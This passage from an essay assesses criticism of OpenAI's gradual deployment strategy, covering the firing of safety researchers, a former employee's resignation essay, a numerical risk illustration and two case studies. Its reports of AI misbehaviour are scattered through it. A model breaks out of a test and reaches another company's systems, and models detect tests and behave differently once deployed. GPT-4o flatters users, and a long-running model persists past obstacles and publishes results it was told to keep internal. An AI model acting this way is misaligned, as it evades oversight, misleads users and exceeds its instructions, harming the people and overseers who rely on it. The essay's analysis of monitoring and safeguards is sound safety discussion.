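In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and reached another company's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

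Even with a good law, proving why a company fired someone would still be a problem. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the discrimination.

### The firings of October 2026

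The same problem came up again on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

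A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They first urged the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to back out. Second, they recommended that OpenAI preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, and avoid developments that weaken it for as long as safety depends on such monitoring. They also wanted OpenAI to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

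The letter praises OpenAI's earlier openness. The three wrote that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", that this was part of what made the company special, and that the summer's work with outside auditors was among their proudest achievements. They complained that conduct OpenAI had considered normal a month earlier could now get people fired. That praise is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's "chilling effect" unless the culture had improved since 2024. This is possible, as Wang returned to the company only in 2025.

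OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

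The researchers acknowledge some of the conduct that may have led to the allegations, but deny that it broke the rules. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving examples, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni shared materials outside the company while working on industry-wide commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details first and that senior people supported the work. Wang had been using an executive's inbox for recruiting and opened a sensitive email in it. She says she had already asked IT to remove her access, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about less monitorable models.

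OpenAI's statements leave METR's role in the firings unclear. The company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests this work was part of it.

The researchers also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, which weakens their account. Korbak is less likely to have broken a clear rule, but he had to rely on his own reading of the company's norms, and his managers may in good faith have read them differently. METR knows what Korbak told it and could settle part of this, but it declined to comment, and what the two sides published that week doesn't settle the rest.

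An earlier case dates from 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. He says he was fired for leaking after he shared a document with outside researchers, although he had removed the confidential parts. He also says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In both cases, the employees say they followed the norms of the time. A company that tolerates informal contact with outsiders for years can later use that contact as grounds to dismiss many of the people who had it, whatever its real reason.

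Former staff can clearly speak more freely than they could in early 2024. Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticised OpenAI in public a week after losing their jobs, which could have cost them a lot of money under the old exit agreement. It is less clear how freely current staff can speak, and this affects how much outside evaluators can learn. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face audit and provided data on only one week of the incident. With access that narrow, evaluators depend heavily on the employees who answer their questions. If those employees think a candid answer could get them fired, the evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI gives them the access it promised.

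## Does the criticism show that gradual deployment fails as a safety strategy?

Most of the criticism doesn't show that gradual deployment fails as a safety strategy. Leike and Campbell described a company that neglected its safety work, which could happen even if the strategy were sound. Robinson criticized the strategy itself in October 2026, arguing that trial and error is the wrong method for systems as capable as the ones OpenAI now builds. To judge that argument, it helps to know what must be true for gradual deployment to reduce risk.

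### What OpenAI's argument needs

Five things have to be true together:

1. The steps between systems are small, so no release brings a sudden new danger.
2. Failures are recoverable, meaning that people can stop the system, repair the damage and carry on.
3. Lessons carry over, so a safeguard built for one system still helps with its successor.
4. The company acts on what it has learned before the next release.
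5. Releases teach more about safety than they cost by speeding up competition.

Leike's complaint, that safety processes had taken a back seat to products, is about whether the company acts in time. Even if he is right, the other four conditions could still hold. Saunders disliked the attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards, which is a problem mainly if some failures do too much harm or can't be fixed.

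Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI was racing concerns competition, the hardest condition to test because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. Altman seems to accept that the race has a downside. He has backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

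### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, approves of gradual deployment. His criticism in March 2025 was about how OpenAI had just described its own history. The company had written that it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump.

Brundage, who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, wrote on X that no part of it rested on that view. OpenAI first gave a few news outlets a demo, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said the company shared lessons at each step and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. In his view, the launch "foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". Strictly speaking,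 it was a staged release, because OpenAI was widening access to a single model. Nolan notes that OpenAI's 2025 post did not mention staged deployment.

OpenAI's reason for holding back GPT-2 affects how cautious it should be now. If it acted on a theory it has since dropped, the delay was a mistake it needn't repeat. But if OpenAI waited because it couldn't yet tell what people would do with the model, the same reason applies to every new model. Brundage thought the retelling set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

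OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. Brundage has firsthand knowledge, though others at the company may have had different motives in 2019. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, as many academics had predicted, but that doesn't show the caution was unreasonable at the time.

Brundage's worry concerns whether OpenAI acts in time. Early evidence of a problem is often vague, and a company that waits for proof may get it only after release. For the most severe risks, the Preparedness Framework puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 before it had confirmed the danger. Brundage's criticism is therefore stronger for harms that the framework doesn't cover.

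### How large the steps are

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more basic objection from outside the company. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He said OpenAI may be unable to do this because some of its systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. He was not convinced that the impact would vary little from one system to the next.

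OpenAI can choose how often it releases a model, but it has less control over how much a new training method changes the model's behaviour. Some evidence from 2026 supports Trager's view. Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating. A model that OpenAI had trained for very long tasks behaved unlike its predecessors in ways that the company's tests missed. Some lessons from earlier models still apply after a large change, though. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against cyberattacks with each launch that year, which would have been difficult if nothing had carried over.

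Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. Even a small step can do lasting damage if the developer fixes the problem only after it has caused harm.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who isn't a programmer, led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-serving employees. His team wrote the documents that explain to outsiders what a model does and what its risks are, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.

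Josh Marshall also writes that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical both of AI triumphalism and of predictions of doom, and came to think he could not dismiss the catastrophic risks. That initial scepticism makes Robinson's account useful, because Kokotajlo's forecasts of catastrophe probably contributed to his low opinion of OpenAI's caution, and a similar expectation is less likely to explain Robinson's criticism.

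Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, shortly after news of the three firings. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He also thought the failures were getting larger as the models grew more powerful, according to a passage that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. Failures were tolerable when they meant a chatbot giving a silly answer, but Robinson thinks they no longer are, and he wrote that the "time for trial and error is over".

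As evidence, he cited events from the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach in July, which arose during testing, not after a release. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, also reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in tests. OpenAI tightened its security, but its defences soon failed again, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatised Chinese retelling of the essay. In that account, the monitoring system raised an alarm, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and the training run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

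Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, and blamed the mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" rather than on individual carelessness. He wrote that a workplace where such mistakes can happen is "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than ..." (*AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Japan Today).

One of Robinson's two main remedies is to run AI labs more like nuclear plants or airlines, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). If two safeguards fail independently, each one time in a hundred, both fail together only one time in ten thousand. Independence is hard to achieve with AI, since a model that can tell when it is being tested might defeat several safeguards at once. Robinson wrote that,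 to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down, and that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do".

The other remedy is to develop the science first. Robinson thinks the industry has yet to define alignment properly, let alone achieve it. Before anyone builds a much stronger model, he wants researchers to be able to ensure that a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching. Trager had made a related complaint in 2025, finding it strange that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from theory and towards testing when it could use both.

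The two remedies leave open who should make the labs change. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted to look beyond particular rules and new laws to culture. But he believed the pressure would have to come from outside, because staff who are always rushing rarely get to consider big changes. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he argued for government regulation.

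OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI held back a model that same week, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's safety tests.

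This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down. It is a weaker answer to the claim that gradual deployment itself leads to failures, because OpenAI promised some of these improvements after the failures had happened.

One weakness in Robinson's comparison is that aviation also became safe partly by investigating crashes. Aviation differs from AI in that a crash has a limited toll and regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. The comparison therefore supports adding more safeguards before deployment, but it gives no reason to stop learning from use.

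He warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once deployed. If so, lab tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. This supports OpenAI's argument that developers need to deploy models to learn how they behave, but it also makes the first deployment more dangerous.

The summer's incidents are better evidence about how OpenAI develops its models than about how it releases them. Slower public launches would not by themselves have prevented a failure in testing. The incidents most weaken the assumption, behind OpenAI's case for gradual release, that a model does little harm while staff examine it in the laboratory.

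Some readers were unimpressed for another reason, including one quoted by 凤凰网 who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That's a fair question to ask a critic, but the answer has no bearing on whether failures must grow as systems do.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose each release multiplies the chance of a serious failure by *r* and the harm from such a failure by *g*. Learning from releases pushes *r* below 1, while growing capability pushes *g* above 1. Expected harm is the chance of failure times the harm it would cause, so after *n* further releases, expected harm equals its starting value times (*r* × *g*)ⁿ. Expected harm falls only if *r* × *g* is below 1.

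In the invented figures below, a failure would cost $10 million and initially has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $1 million. Each release is assumed to halve that chance.

| | Chance of failure after four releases | Cost of a failure | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost triples each time (*g* = 3) | 0.625% | $810 million | $5.1 million |
| Cost grows by half each time (*g* = 1.5) | 0.625% | $51 million | $0.32 million |

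In the first row, the company gets steadily better at preventing failures, but the expected loss still ends up about five times higher than at the start. In the second row, the expected loss falls to about a third of its starting value. If the chance of a failure halves each time, the expected loss stays the same when the damage from a failure doubles each time.

Failures keep happening and grow in scale in both rows, so Robinson's two claims could be true even if the strategy works. To show that it fails, he would have to show that the harm from each failure is growing faster than the likelihood of failure is falling, and nobody seems to have measured either rate for OpenAI's models. The other critics' points affect the same calculation. A company that rushes has less time to fix the problems it found, which raises *r*, and larger steps between models probably raise *g*.

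Expected loss is a poor measure of irreversible harm because it counts a disaster as a large loss that a run of good releases can offset. After some disasters there would be no further releases, and nobody could use the lesson. The relevant measure is then the chance that the disaster ever happens. At a steady 1% per release, that chance reaches about 18% over 20 releases. If the risk per release starts at 1% and halves each time, the total stays below 2% however many releases follow. But the developer has to achieve that halving without ever seeing the failure, by learning from near misses or milder failures of the same kind.

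Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's overseers, takes this possibility seriously. He once led alignment work at the company and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, he wrote at the time that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and Robinson quoted him. The Preparedness Framework shows that OpenAI accepts the principle too. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI can recognise those harms early enough and whether its safeguards will hold.

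### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI reported on 2 May that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

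OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then said it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

This was a small step, an update to an existing model, and it still went wrong. OpenAI could reverse the update within days, but not what people had already done on the model's advice. Gradual deployment is supposed to reveal problems that testing misses. Here, human testers had noticed a possible problem before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of what users enjoyed. Seven weeks earlier, Brundage had described this burden of proof on people who raise concerns.

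The episode supports Leike's kind of criticism much more than Robinson's. A company following the same strategy could have listened to its testers and delayed the update. How well OpenAI applied the lesson to later models is less clear, and the before-and-after figures that Adler asked for that October would have helped to show this.

### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's best example of gradual deployment working involves a model it had not released to the public. The company built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not caught. It often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models tended to stop.

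OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that, after pausing access, the company turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole task, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

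Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

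According to the evidence OpenAI gives, it learned something its tests had missed and acted before widening access. This supports learning from use, even though OpenAI chose the replays and graded the results itself. The model's persistence also supports Trager's worry, because it was a large enough change that tests designed for shorter tasks no longer covered it.

But the case supports a narrower conclusion than the one OpenAI drew. The users were a small number of OpenAI's own staff, and the company could switch the model off. This was closer to the early part of a staged release than to releasing successive models to the public, and it is not evidence that a wide launch would have gone as well. The testing failures that Robinson cites happened the same summer, which suggests that the lessons from this model either did not reach OpenAI's other test systems in time or did not apply to them.

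Even with these limits, OpenAI couldn't undo everything. Staff had told the model to share one task's results only inside the company, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7.
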